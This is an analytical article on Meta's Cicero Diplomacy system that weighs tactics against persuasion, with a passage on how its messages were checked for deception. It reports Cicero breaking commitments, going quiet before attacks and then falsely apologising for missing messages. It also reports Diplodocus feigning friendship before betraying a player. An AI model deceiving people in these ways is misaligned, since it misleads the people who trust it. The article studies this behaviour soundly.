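# How much of Cicero's success at Diplomacy came from persuasion and how much from tactics

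## The game, the system and the disputed explanation of its wins

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that Allan Calhamer devised in the 1950s, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. It has no dice, and after a random draw for countries, the players' decisions determine everything that happens on the board. Players spend much of the game negotiating in private, and the rules don't require them to keep their agreements. In November 2022 Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced Cicero, an AI system that played the full game, including the conversation, against people in an online league and scored more than twice their average. Because Diplomacy is known for negotiation and betrayal, many people took the result as evidence that a machine had learned to persuade, and some took it as evidence that it had learned to deceive. Cicero may also have won mostly because it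 moved its armies better than its opponents did.

### How a turn works

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, the scoring territories. Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. A power can keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each supply center it holds, so capturing a center usually gains it a unit. Once the twelve centers that start unowned have been taken, a capture usually also means that another power loses a unit.

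A player who holds 18 centers wins outright, but games usually end when the players agree to a draw or reach a date fixed beforehand. In Meta's experiments, play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score depended on the square of their number of centers, so twelve centers earned four times as much as six. Doing well therefore usually means finishing with a large part of the map without winning outright.

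Each turn starts with players negotiating privately in pairs. They can discuss anything they like, such as joint attacks, truces or rumors about a third player. Then everyone secretly writes orders for all their units, and all the orders are revealed at once, so players must decide whether to rely on an ally's promise before seeing whether the ally keeps it.

The support order makes negotiation necessary. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a region, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A second unit has to give up its own move to add its strength to the attack. In an example from Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy with support from another French army in neighboring Gascony. The attack has the strength of two units against one, so France takes Burgundy and the German army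 has to retreat or disband.

If the army in Gascony were English instead, it could still support the French move, because the rules let a player support anyone's unit. But the support order must name the exact move, so England would have to know, or guess, that France is going from Marseilles to Burgundy. The French player writes the same order in every row of this table.

| What the other players order | Attack | Defense | Result |
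|---|---|---|---|
| England supports Marseilles to Burgundy | 2 | 1 | France takes Burgundy |
| England promised support but orders its army to hold | 1 | 1 | Nobody moves |
| England supports the attack; a German army in Munich supports Burgundy | 2 | 2 | Nobody moves |
| England supports the attack; an Italian army in Spain attacks Gascony, which cancels the support | 1 | 1 | Nobody moves |

Whether France gets Burgundy depends on what three other people do, and each of them may have acted on something they heard a few minutes earlier. If France succeeds, someone who saw only the board would credit a well-chosen attack, while someone who read only the messages would credit a well-made request. England might also have helped without being asked, because a weaker Germany suited it, so even an ally's support does not prove that talking achieved anything.

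A few days after Meta announced Cicero, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two AI researchers with no part in the project, described how moves and messages in Diplomacy depend on each other. A player's best move depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect that player to do, and messages can change those expectations. What to say depends in turn on which moves the player wants the others to make.

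In silent Diplomacy, which players call "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy, nobody can send messages. The map, the orders and the support rule stay the same, but players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. This makes it useful for judging how well a player can do through good moves alone.

Players can still communicate to some extent through their moves in silent games, though. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero and also played silent games against Diplodocus, Meta's bot for that variant. In one game Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into a home center of Zijlstra's Austria, which would normally look like an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones in place, which had no tactical use. Zijlstra read this as an offer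 of friendship, began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus then immediately attacked and crippled Austria.

### Cicero and what people made of it

Cicero combines a language model that writes messages with a planning engine that predicts the other players' orders and chooses Cicero's own. Meta's researchers took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further on the conversations from about 40,000 games on the website webDiplomacy. During play, the planning engine supplies an intent, meaning the orders planned for Cicero and for the player it is addressing, and the language model writes a message to fit. Filters then remove messages that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues published the design and the league results in *Science* in 2022, under the title *Human-level play in the game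 of Diplomacy*.

Meta's announcement (2022) emphasized Cicero's negotiating. It called Diplomacy "a game about people rather than pieces" and said that Cicero negotiated so effectively that people often preferred working with it to working with other humans. The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022) credited Cicero with "skills of negotiation, trickery and forethought", which later researchers quote as "adept at negotiation and trickery". Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that the system showed how easily people can be fooled. The editor's summary in *Science* was headed "AI masters Diplomacy", but its text more modestly described performance well above the human average in an online league.

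Accounts of Cicero's honesty differ. In The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, an academic AI researcher called it "almost entirely honest" and expected opponents who knew this to exploit it easily. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. Its developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". But in the survey *AI Deception* (2023), researchers who had reviewed Cicero's game transcripts accused it of breaking its commitments and telling "bald-faced lies".

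Some of this disagreement is about words. In the article that uses "trickery" in its opening, Meta's researchers also explain that Cicero played worse when it was deceptive, that they filtered its messages to make it more honest, and that it could still "strategically leave out" information. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post that Cicero would not give an opponent all the details of its attack plan. A reader could fairly call that either trickery or ordinary discretion in a player who tells no lies.

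The league scores alone could not settle why Cicero won, because it was both talking and planning throughout. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to test the popular accounts of its success. They noted that the original evaluation looked only at whether Cicero won, which left it unclear whether the success came from its use of language or from its strategic model.

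The 2024 study found, from games against bots and against people, that Cicero relied on strategy. Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, said in an interview for Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a news article from his institute at the University of Southern California, that anyone who follows what Cicero says over a whole game will find that "it's garbage". Meta, by contrast, had described Cicero as a negotiator whom people sought out. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents a way to test any language model on the game, cites the 2024 study as showing that Cicero's success came mainly from superior strategy.

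### Tactics, persuasion, deception and lies

*Tactics* means the choice of moves on the board, over one turn or many, and excludes anything a player says to the others. Much of the writing on Cicero calls this "strategy".

*Persuasion* means talking another player into a move they would not otherwise have made. If England planned to leave its army in Gascony idle but supports the attack on Burgundy because France asked, France has persuaded England. This counts as persuasion even if France was completely honest.

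*Deception* is leading someone into a false belief to gain an advantage. A player can do this with a message, a silence or a move on the board. In Zijlstra's game, which was played without messages, the friendly support orders would count as deception if a person had planned them for that purpose.

A *lie* is a narrower term, meaning a statement that the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to mislead. In an example from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders its army in Berlin to Prussia and its fleet in Kiel to Berlin, but both moves fail because Russia's army stays where it is. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top players deceive deliberately without saying anything untrue, so counting lies will miss part of the deception. A broken promise need not be a lie, since a player can agree to a plan in good faith and later change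 their mind.

### Three questions

With those meanings fixed, the dispute about Cicero comes apart into three questions:

1. Would Cicero have won without talking?
2. Did its messages change what other players did?
3. Were the messages that did so false?

People often run these together, as if a win at Diplomacy implied persuasion and persuasion implied deceit. Neither step holds.

Knowing whether Cicero would have won without messages would not show how much persuasion contributed. If it would have won, its messages might still have changed other players' orders and added a few supply centers to its wins, or they might have had no effect. If it would have lost, persuasion is one possible explanation, but a player who never answers can also look hostile and attract attacks, which a few bland, friendly messages might be enough to prevent. The planning engine also uses what other players write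 to predict their orders, so a Cicero cut off from all messages would lose that help along with the chance to argue its case.

A message can also change someone's mind without being false. Bakhtin and colleagues printed an exchange from a test game in which Cicero, as France, and one of the paper's authors, as Turkey, both wanted Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey objected that these were impossible targets, Cicero explained the fleet moves that would bring Rome within reach, and Turkey conceded the point. Meta chose this example to show Cicero at its best, and a Diplomacy player who agrees to a move may not go on to order it. But if Turkey did follow the advice, Cicero persuaded Turkey by pointing out a good move, with no obvious falsehood.

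Cicero sometimes contradicted itself by mistake. In one case that Meta published, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then went back on the request. Such a mistake can mislead the other player without being part of a plan to deceive.

According to Zijlstra in Dharna and colleagues, Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, but when it meant to do something a player would dislike, it tended to stop writing to that player because its filters rejected every honest message as strategically harmful. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the player's message in time. The player would frequently accept this and keep cooperating, provided Cicero had not used the excuse on them before. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the excuse from its training games, where people often write something similar after a silence. A person who wrote that apology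 after reading the message would be lying, but it is harder to say whether the same is true of a system that has learned what people usually write at that point.

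## How Cicero's moves and messages affect each other

Cicero repeats its cycle of planning, writing and filtering many times in a turn, starting again whenever it sends or receives a message. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis remarked on how much of this structure Meta's researchers had designed by hand. Having many separate parts makes Cicero complicated, but it also makes it possible to follow a message through the system and see where it could have helped Cicero win.

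Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a game in which Cicero plays France and is fighting England, although both would gain by stopping. Cicero has just offered to stop fighting so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. England might accept, refuse, or accept on terms that would leave France exposed.

### Predicting orders from the board and the conversation

Cicero starts with a model that imitates people. Meta's researchers trained this model on games from webDiplomacy to predict the orders of all seven powers from the board, the recent moves and the messages that one player has sent and received. A power with many units has too many possible combinations of orders to examine them all, so Cicero keeps only 35 for each player. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero draws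 some candidates from the imitation model and others from a model that never sees messages, which can turn up unusual but strong moves. Cicero then keeps the candidates that the imitation model rates as most likely.

A model that only imitates human players is easy to mislead with false messages. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia, which much preferred that the army go to Belgium, then thanked England for agreeing to send it there. England had not agreed, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. People seldom thank each other for agreements they haven't made, so in the training games such thanks nearly always came before the matching orders. A player could therefore have talked a bot that relied on imitation out of its best move by thanking it for a promise it had never made. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's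 announcement of the system, gives this weakness as the reason for adding a planning step.

### Weighing words against interests

The planning step uses an algorithm named piKL, which assumes that players tend to act as people usually do but also want a good result. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it. In silent Diplomacy they found that it predicted people's orders as accurately as imitation did, while playing much better. It treats the current turn as a small game of its own, in which each player $i$ tries to maximize

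$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

- $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each set of orders the player might submit, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies.
- $u_i$ is the score the player can expect if everyone follows those policies.
- $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction for the player, which takes the conversation into account.
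- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from that prediction, and is zero when the two are the same.
- $\lambda$ sets how heavily such a departure counts against the player.

The policy that strikes the best balance follows a short rule:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a) \, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $a$ is one possible set of orders, $\tau_i(a)$ is its probability according to the imitation model, and $Q_i(a)$ is the score player $i$ can expect from it, given what the others will probably do. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Cicero calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Scores are shares of the whole game's points, so the average player gets one seventh, or about 0.14. The prediction stays close to the imitation model when $\lambda$ is large,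 but even slight differences in expected score outweigh that model's probabilities when $\lambda$ is small.

Each player's best orders depend on everyone else's, so piKL has to repeat its calculation. On each pass, it works out the expected scores against the average of its earlier predictions, applies the rule and adds the result to the average. Cicero makes 256 passes for each of the other players.

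Suppose, with invented numbers, that England can either withdraw, which is worth 0.10 to it, or attack, which is worth 0.12. The imitation model gives withdrawal a probability of 0.2 before England replies to the French offer and 0.7 after a friendly reply. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the weights before the reply are $0.2 \times e^{1.0}$, or about 0.54, for withdrawing and $0.8 \times e^{1.2}$, or about 2.66, for attacking. Dividing 0.54 by the total of 3.20 gives withdrawal a probability of 17%. The same calculation after the reply gives 66%. The right half of the table swaps the two values, so that withdrawing is worth more to England.

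| Predicted chance that England withdraws (invented numbers) | Attacking pays better: before reply | Attacking pays better: after reply | Withdrawing pays better: before reply | Withdrawing pays better: after reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| piKL, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 17% | 66% | 23% | 74% |
| piKL, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 3% | 24% | 65% | 95% |

Cicero discounts a message when acting on it would go against the sender's interest. The friendly reply multiplies the odds of withdrawal by about nine in every row, so Cicero never ignores it. But with $\lambda$ at 0.01, the extra 0.02 that England would gain by attacking divides those odds by about seven, and the reply is no longer enough to make withdrawal the more likely outcome. Cicero gets this protection against lies by predicting what England will order, without trying to classify the message as honest or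 dishonest.

In practice Cicero uses six values for $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.3, all equally likely, because it can't be sure whether England plays more from habit or from calculation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this refinement to train Diplodocus in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Averaging over these values would raise the predicted chance of an attack from about 8% to 35% in the invented case where attacking gains more. Cicero also raises $\lambda$ when the position is very uncertain, and multiplies it by ten on the first turn, when people choose among many customary openings.

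In the game that Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate, England's reply made a large difference to Cicero's plans:

- When England agreed and asked France to pull its fleet back, Cicero predicted an English withdrawal with 85% probability. It pulled the fleet back and began moving its armies away from the coast.
- When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It sent its fleet against Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast.
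- When England offered to withdraw if France moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulled back the fleet but left the armies where they were, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

Reading opponents' messages could therefore help Cicero win even if it persuaded no one. Opponents can also suggest moves it had not considered. The researchers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, said that Cicero evaluates such a move and plays it if it is good.

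Cicero also has to allow for what each player has not heard. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France cannot react to the plan because it hasn't heard about it. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately for each player, using only its conversation with that player. It fills in the other five powers' orders with the model that doesn't use messages.

### Choosing orders and something to ask for

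Cicero next combines its six separate predictions into one prediction for the whole turn. The other players have also been talking privately to each other, so Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those in which the orders fit together the way allies' orders would. It then looks for its own best reply.

Cicero mostly picks the orders with the highest expected score, but it adds a small bonus for orders that a person would probably give after the same conversation. The bonus is $\lambda \log \tau_i(a)$, where $\tau_i(a)$ is the probability that a person would give orders $a$ and $\lambda$ is 0.003. If the conversation makes one set of orders ten times likelier than another, Cicero still picks the less likely set if its expected score is at least 0.007 higher. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the bonus small so that Cicero could depart from what people would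 do when that was a poor choice. As a result, the conversation influences Cicero's predictions of other players' orders more than it influences Cicero's own orders.

The chosen orders become Cicero's half of the intent. The other half is a set of orders for the listener, and choosing it is the closest Cicero comes to deciding what to persuade someone of. Cicero considers only sets that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in piKL's prediction and in a second model that predicts what people would talk about at that point in the conversation. From these, it picks the set that is best for itself.

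Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cutoff is 5% and piKL gives England a 50% chance of attacking Belgium, a 6% chance of supporting a French attack there and a 2% chance of abandoning London. Cicero can ask for the support, but it will not ask England to abandon London. It can therefore try to persuade players to do things they probably would not have done unprompted, but not anything very surprising. Because piKL favors orders that benefit the player who gives them, many of the suggestions that pass the cutoff will also be good for the listener.

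### Writing, checking and withholding messages

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. To train it, the researchers had to know which orders each of nearly 13 million human messages was about. They used another model to label every message with the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. When players lied, their real orders didn't match their messages and would have been misleading labels, so the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive before training the labelling model.

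According to MetaAI_Official, during play Cicero always gives its language model the orders it intends to submit. This makes it easier for an ally to coordinate with Cicero, but it prevents Cicero from planning a bluff. A human playing France might promise England peace to catch it off guard, whereas if Cicero plans to attack England, the orders its language model uses to write to England include the attack.

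Intents made the messages more relevant and somewhat better. Two expert players who worked on the project rated messages for 126 situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They judged that 93% of the messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 83% from a version that was given the board but no intent. They rated only 37% as notably good by the standard of an average human player, up from 29% without intents.

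Cicero then filters its draft messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected about half of all messages. Another check removes messages that would make Cicero's own planned orders seem less likely.

A third filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's score. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero adds the message to the conversation, predicts the listener's orders again and calculates how well its own planned orders would do against them. If Cicero were playing France, a message telling England where it planned to attack would score badly, because England would defend the place. If the best and worst candidates differ in expected score by at least 0.007, or by at least 10%, Cicero drops the worst three and chooses at random from the other five.

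The filter helps Cicero avoid messages that would hurt its position, but it does little to find persuasive ones. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would act about 15% of the time, and even when it does, the message with the best predicted effect is no more likely to be chosen than four others. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. When experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had dropped, they preferred the kept ones in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference, against the 50% expected by chance.

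Staying silent is sometimes the most useful choice, since even a polite reply can give away a plan. A separate timing model, trained on when people write to each other, predicts whether Cicero should send a message at all. But the intent isn't one of its inputs, so it can't withhold a message because an attack is coming. The score filter can't produce silence by itself either, because it always leaves five messages to choose from. The silences that Zijlstra noticed before hostile moves would therefore have to come at least partly from the other filters or the timing model.

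The researchers worried more that Cicero would write too little. The top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, and a model that copied the average would miss chances to coordinate, so they had Cicero try to write to every player on each turn of the first two game years. After that, it tried to write to any player its plan involved in a joint attack or in giving or receiving help.

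Cicero makes a new plan each time it sends or receives a message, and it submits the latest one when time runs out. An agreement with Italy can therefore change its orders toward Austria less than a minute later. It can also make an earlier message to Austria untrue, even though that message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. The league's five-minute turns made this harder to manage. Each conversation ran on a separate machine, and Cicero stopped writing a reply only if the same player sent a new message, so a message to Germany could be based on a plan that did not yet account for Italy's latest message.

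### What limited persuasion

Every expected score in this process comes from a value function, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from a position. The researchers trained it on games that Cicero played against copies of itself without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computing power. Its estimates still reflect some effects of talk, such as the tendency of some powers to work together, because the researchers kept the simulated players' orders close to those in human games, where allies had often arranged their moves in private.

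The value function doesn't take players' messages as input. If the units and recent moves are the same, it gives a position the same score whether Austria has just thanked Cicero for keeping its word or sworn revenge. A message that earns Austria's goodwill for next year therefore can't raise the score unless it also changes someone's orders this turn.

Cicero's planning about talk also stops at the end of the current turn. Both the choice of what to ask for and the score filter consider only the orders that players are about to reveal. An intent includes some orders for later turns, but these come from imitation rather than planning. Planning for a single turn is still useful, since one support order can decide who takes a supply center, but it leaves out the slow work of building trust with a neighbor. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect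 a relationship over the course of a game.

Nothing in Cicero's published design works out which player's support it will need later in the game and plans how to win that player's favor, although Meta AI said Cicero could do this. Cicero might still have won people over, because its language model learned from players who were trying to do so, and a friendly message can work even if its effect wasn't planned. However, the models that processed the conversation usually received only the last few turns, so a promise from early in the game could be missing from their input.

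The intents contained only orders for two players. The researchers considered adding a message's tone or a third player's moves, but richer intents would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planning engine to choose. The planning engine could therefore decide that Turkey should move toward Rome, but not whether to persuade Turkey with a threat, a question or a patient explanation. The language model determined the approach by writing what a person might have written. Marcus and Davis point out that human players presumably think about what others want and how they would react to a threat, whereas Cicero never represents such thoughts directly. If Cicero's part in persuasion was this limited, it is less surprising that Wongkamjan and colleagues could limit its ability to communicate without making it win less.

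## The 2022 league games against people who did not know

Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These games made it famous. They are good evidence of how well it played against people who took it for a human, but much weaker evidence of why it won.

### How Meta set up the games

The researchers first planned to test Cicero in games that allow 24 hours for each turn. One such game can take months, so, as MetaAI_Official explained, they could not have played enough of them. They switched to a "blitz" league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. A full game, to the end of 1908, had 16 turns and fitted into two hours. Cicero played for 72 hours in total and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

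Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, in which 82 people played against Cicero. According to MetaAI_Official, these players included newcomers and people with good results in other tournaments. Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who reported beating Cicero twice and losing to it once, remembered a wide range of skill but nobody Diplomacy players would rank at the very top. The user added that some participants who had helped with playtesting and design were "pretty good".

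Players could not see each other's usernames, and nobody told them when a game included a bot, although webDiplomacy has a general notice about AI research on the site. Brown and colleagues say they did not disclose the bot because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass for a person, and because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In the team's earlier experiments with silent Diplomacy, several players tried to work out which power was the bot so that they could attack it. After the league games, the researchers told everyone about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

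### What the scores mean

Written as a formula, the league's squared scoring rule gives a player $i$ who finishes with $c_i$ supply centers, in a game without an outright winner, the share

$$s_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. Here is how an invented game would score:

| Power | Centers | Square | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 12 | 144 | 51.8% |
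| France | 8 | 64 | 23.0% |
| Russia | 6 | 36 | 12.9% |
| England | 5 | 25 | 9.0% |
| Italy | 3 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Austria, Germany | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If France had taken one more center from Turkey on the last turn, its share would have risen to 81/272, or 29.8%. Taking the center from Italy instead would have raised it to 27.9%. One well-supported attack can therefore add five to seven percentage points, and attacking the leader adds more.

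Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' average was 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues correctly report this as more than double, but the second number follows from the first. The seven shares in a game add up to 100%, so if Cicero takes 25.8%, the other six players must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. A more useful comparison is with the average player's share of one seventh, or 14.3%, which Cicero beat by a factor of 1.8. Its average was a little better than France's result in the invented game. Brown and colleagues mention that other players almost never eliminated it early.

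Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. In Brown and colleagues' list of every participant's average score, Cicero came 10th out of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so they needed just one good result. Without the one-game players, Cicero was fourth out of 46, which is the "top 10%" in Meta's announcement. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it was second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games, which is a reason not to call its play in the league superhuman.

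Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league, but this adds little to the evidence. Only six of the 21 participants played at least five of the games, and the organizers ranked people by the average of their best three results from a maximum of six games. Someone who played six games could therefore drop their three worst results, while someone who played three had to count them all.

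### How talking changed Cicero's orders

One analysis of the league games separates the effect of talk from the rest of Cicero's play. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero planned before any of that turn's messages with the orders it finally submitted. They also worked out what Diplodocus-High, a version of Meta's bot for silent Diplomacy, would have ordered in the same positions.

They then counted support orders between different players, since agreements most often show up on the board in these orders. In the table below, a support is "coordinated" if it backs a move the other player actually made. It is "effective" if the turn would have ended differently had the supporting unit held its position. The last two columns include the supports a player received as well as those it gave. All figures are averages per game.

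| Whose orders | Supports given to others | Supports given to others' moves | Coordinated | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final orders | 6.88 | 4.08 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Cicero, before that turn's talk | 5.78 | 3.55 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.38 | 3.63 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Human players in the same games | 6.92 | 4.80 | 3.51 | 1.72 |

Over the 40 games, Cicero's final orders produced 104 coordinated supports, compared with 83 for its early orders and 63 for Diplodocus-High's. The totals for effective supports, which changed what happened on the board, were 59, 44 and 39. So revising its orders during the conversations gave Cicero about one extra coordinated support every two games, and 15 extra effective supports in total.

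This is good evidence that talking helped Cicero coordinate with people. The first two rows come from the same planning engine in the same positions, before and after the turn's conversation. The comparison with Diplodocus-High is weaker evidence, because that bot was trained separately and would differ from Cicero even if neither had any messages to read. Diplodocus-High gave the most supports, but about half were for units staying in place, and few of the rest matched what the other player was doing.

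It is harder to tell from these figures whether Cicero persuaded anyone. Only Cicero's orders change from one row to the next, and every row uses the orders the other players submitted after talking to it. Suppose Cicero, as France, plans from the start to attack Burgundy and talks England into supporting the attack. England's support fits Cicero's early orders just as well as its final ones, so there is no difference between the two rows. Now suppose England mentions that it is going to attack Belgium, and Cicero decides to help. Cicero's support appears only in its final orders, so this counts as an improvement, even though it was England that changed Cicero's plans.

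The comparison therefore measures how Cicero adapted to other players much better than how it persuaded them. It also leaves out what earlier conversations achieved, because Cicero's early orders already take account of messages from recent turns. But it may exaggerate how badly Cicero would have coordinated without talking. If England gave up an attack on Belgium during the conversation, Cicero's early order to support that attack would count as a failure. Without the conversation, England might have attacked, and the support would have worked.

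Human players in the same games had about a third more coordinated supports than Cicero, and also more effective ones, yet Cicero's average score was twice theirs. Its lead must have come from something other than the number of supports it arranged. Better moves with its own units are the obvious explanation, but friendly messages may also have kept its neighbors from attacking, which a count of support orders would not show.

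The extra supports also can't be converted into points. Some helped the other player more than Cicero, and their value depended on timing, since a center captured in 1902 provides a unit for the next six years, while one captured in 1908 only adds to the final score. The researchers would have needed to enter a Cicero that could not talk to measure how many points talk was worth, but no such version played in the league. MetaAI_Official said that they never tried one against people, who would probably have found it frustrating, refused to cooperate and soon recognized it as an AI. They did silence Cicero in matches against other bots, but those matches raise other problems.

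### Speed and anonymity

In a five-minute turn, a player negotiating with six people has an average of at most 50 seconds for each, and must also study the board and enter orders. Cicero used separate machines for its conversations and its orders, and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. It could therefore keep comparing possible moves while its opponents typed, and keep up every conversation at once. Short turns might thus have raised its score through its talk as well as its tactics.

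In *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has often played Diplomacy online, emphasized Cicero's messages. Mowshowitz thinks that the main skill in online games is writing to people in detail, because a long message shows that the sender expects to keep working with the recipient. People run out of time to do this and write curtly to the players they are about to attack, whereas Cicero could write at length to everyone. Mowshowitz called its tactics mediocre, based on one filmed game of a person against six bots. One of Cicero's developers replied that expert players generally considered its moves extremely strong.

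The league records only partly support this explanation. In the 17 games for which Brown and colleagues plotted message counts, Cicero sent about as many messages as it received, though it tended to write longer ones in 1901 and 1902, when players are choosing their allies. Cicero could also alarm people by going quiet, much as a human would. In the game that Mowshowitz analyzed, the human player was Russia and had agreed with Austria, one of the bots, that both would stay out of Galicia. When Austria did not answer a message, the player feared an attack and moved in first, which led to a nearly fatal war.

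Short turns probably hid some of Cicero's mistakes too. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that its contradictions and other errors attracted little attention because players were in a hurry and people make similar mistakes. MetaAI_Official pointed out that with 24 hours per turn, players write longer messages and have time to question anything odd, and a bot that has to explain one mistake may make another. Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes might be the hardest, since they would demand both complex messages and quick replies.

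None of the 82 opponents wrote anything during a game that suggested they thought they were playing an AI. After one game, a player said in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Cicero thus passed as human in the league, though under easy conditions. Its opponents had no particular reason to look for a bot, little time to do so, and no usernames to help them compare its behavior across games. In the 2024 study, people who knew that a bot was present learned to recognize it fairly reliably.

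Anonymity may also have earned Cicero points. Many people who lose centers to a treacherous ally will spend the rest of the game on revenge, even if this ruins their own position. Cicero generally did not, because it chose the orders with the best expected score. Mowshowitz argues that it benefited from looking vengeful anyway. Opponents who took it for a person had to consider that it might retaliate, which would have discouraged some of them from attacking, and Cicero seldom hurt its own position by actually retaliating. Players who knew how it behaved could have attacked it more freely. Since nobody could recognize it in the next game, breaking an agreement also did no lasting damage to its reputation.

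Mowshowitz also counts the fixed ending in 1908 among Cicero's advantages. Betraying an ally becomes less risky as the end approaches, because the ally has fewer turns left to respond. People often realize this late. The human in the filmed game began to plan for the ending only in 1907, whereas Cicero's value function takes the year and the scoring system as inputs every time it evaluates a position. But the early finish could also have lowered Cicero's score, since a player who is good at endgames would normally gain from a few more years of play.

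## Matches between bots with the talk removed or altered

Two groups of researchers removed or changed Cicero's messages in games between bots, though nobody entered a silent Cicero in the league. Bots can play hundreds of games and don't get annoyed with a partner who never answers. In 2022 Meta's team found that a Cicero that sent no messages scored less than half as much as one that did. In the 2024 study, changing what Cicero could say made hardly any difference. Meta's silent Cicero did that badly only against bots that were unusually easy to persuade, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

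### One bot against six of another kind

Bakhtin and colleagues tested a single bot in games against six copies of a different bot. The single bot played each of the seven powers 40 times, so each score is an average over 280 games and does not depend on which powers it drew. The games used the league's scoring and end date, and a bot as good as its opponents would average 14.3%.

The six opponents were either Ciceros or imitation agents. An imitation agent chooses its orders, and the intents behind its messages, by predicting what a highly rated human player would do. It reads and sends messages, but it has no planning step to check whether an order is good or a promise is plausible. The researchers ran fewer variants against six Ciceros, because those games took much more computing power.

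| The single bot | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not run |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not run |
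| Cicero neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not run |
| Diplodocus-High, the bot for silent Diplomacy | 11.3% | not run |

The researchers report most of these scores with a margin of 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points but do not define the margin. If the margins are standard errors, as is usual, a gap of three or four points between two versions of Cicero in the first column could easily be due to chance.

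Better planning helped against both kinds of opponent. Cicero scored more than twice an equal share against six imitation agents, while an imitation agent scored less than a third of an equal share against six Ciceros, although both could talk. In the second row, only the value function changed. When Cicero used one trained only on human games instead of the one it had learned by playing against itself, its score fell by about six points in both columns. The value function also affects what Cicero asks for and which messages it filters out, so this test does not completely isolate tactics. But the other rows suggest that the wording and purpose of its messages mattered little in these games, so most of the loss probably came from worse orders.

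### Friendly messages and easy opponents

Against imitation agents, silence was at least as costly as poor planning. These four scores from the table make the comparison easier:

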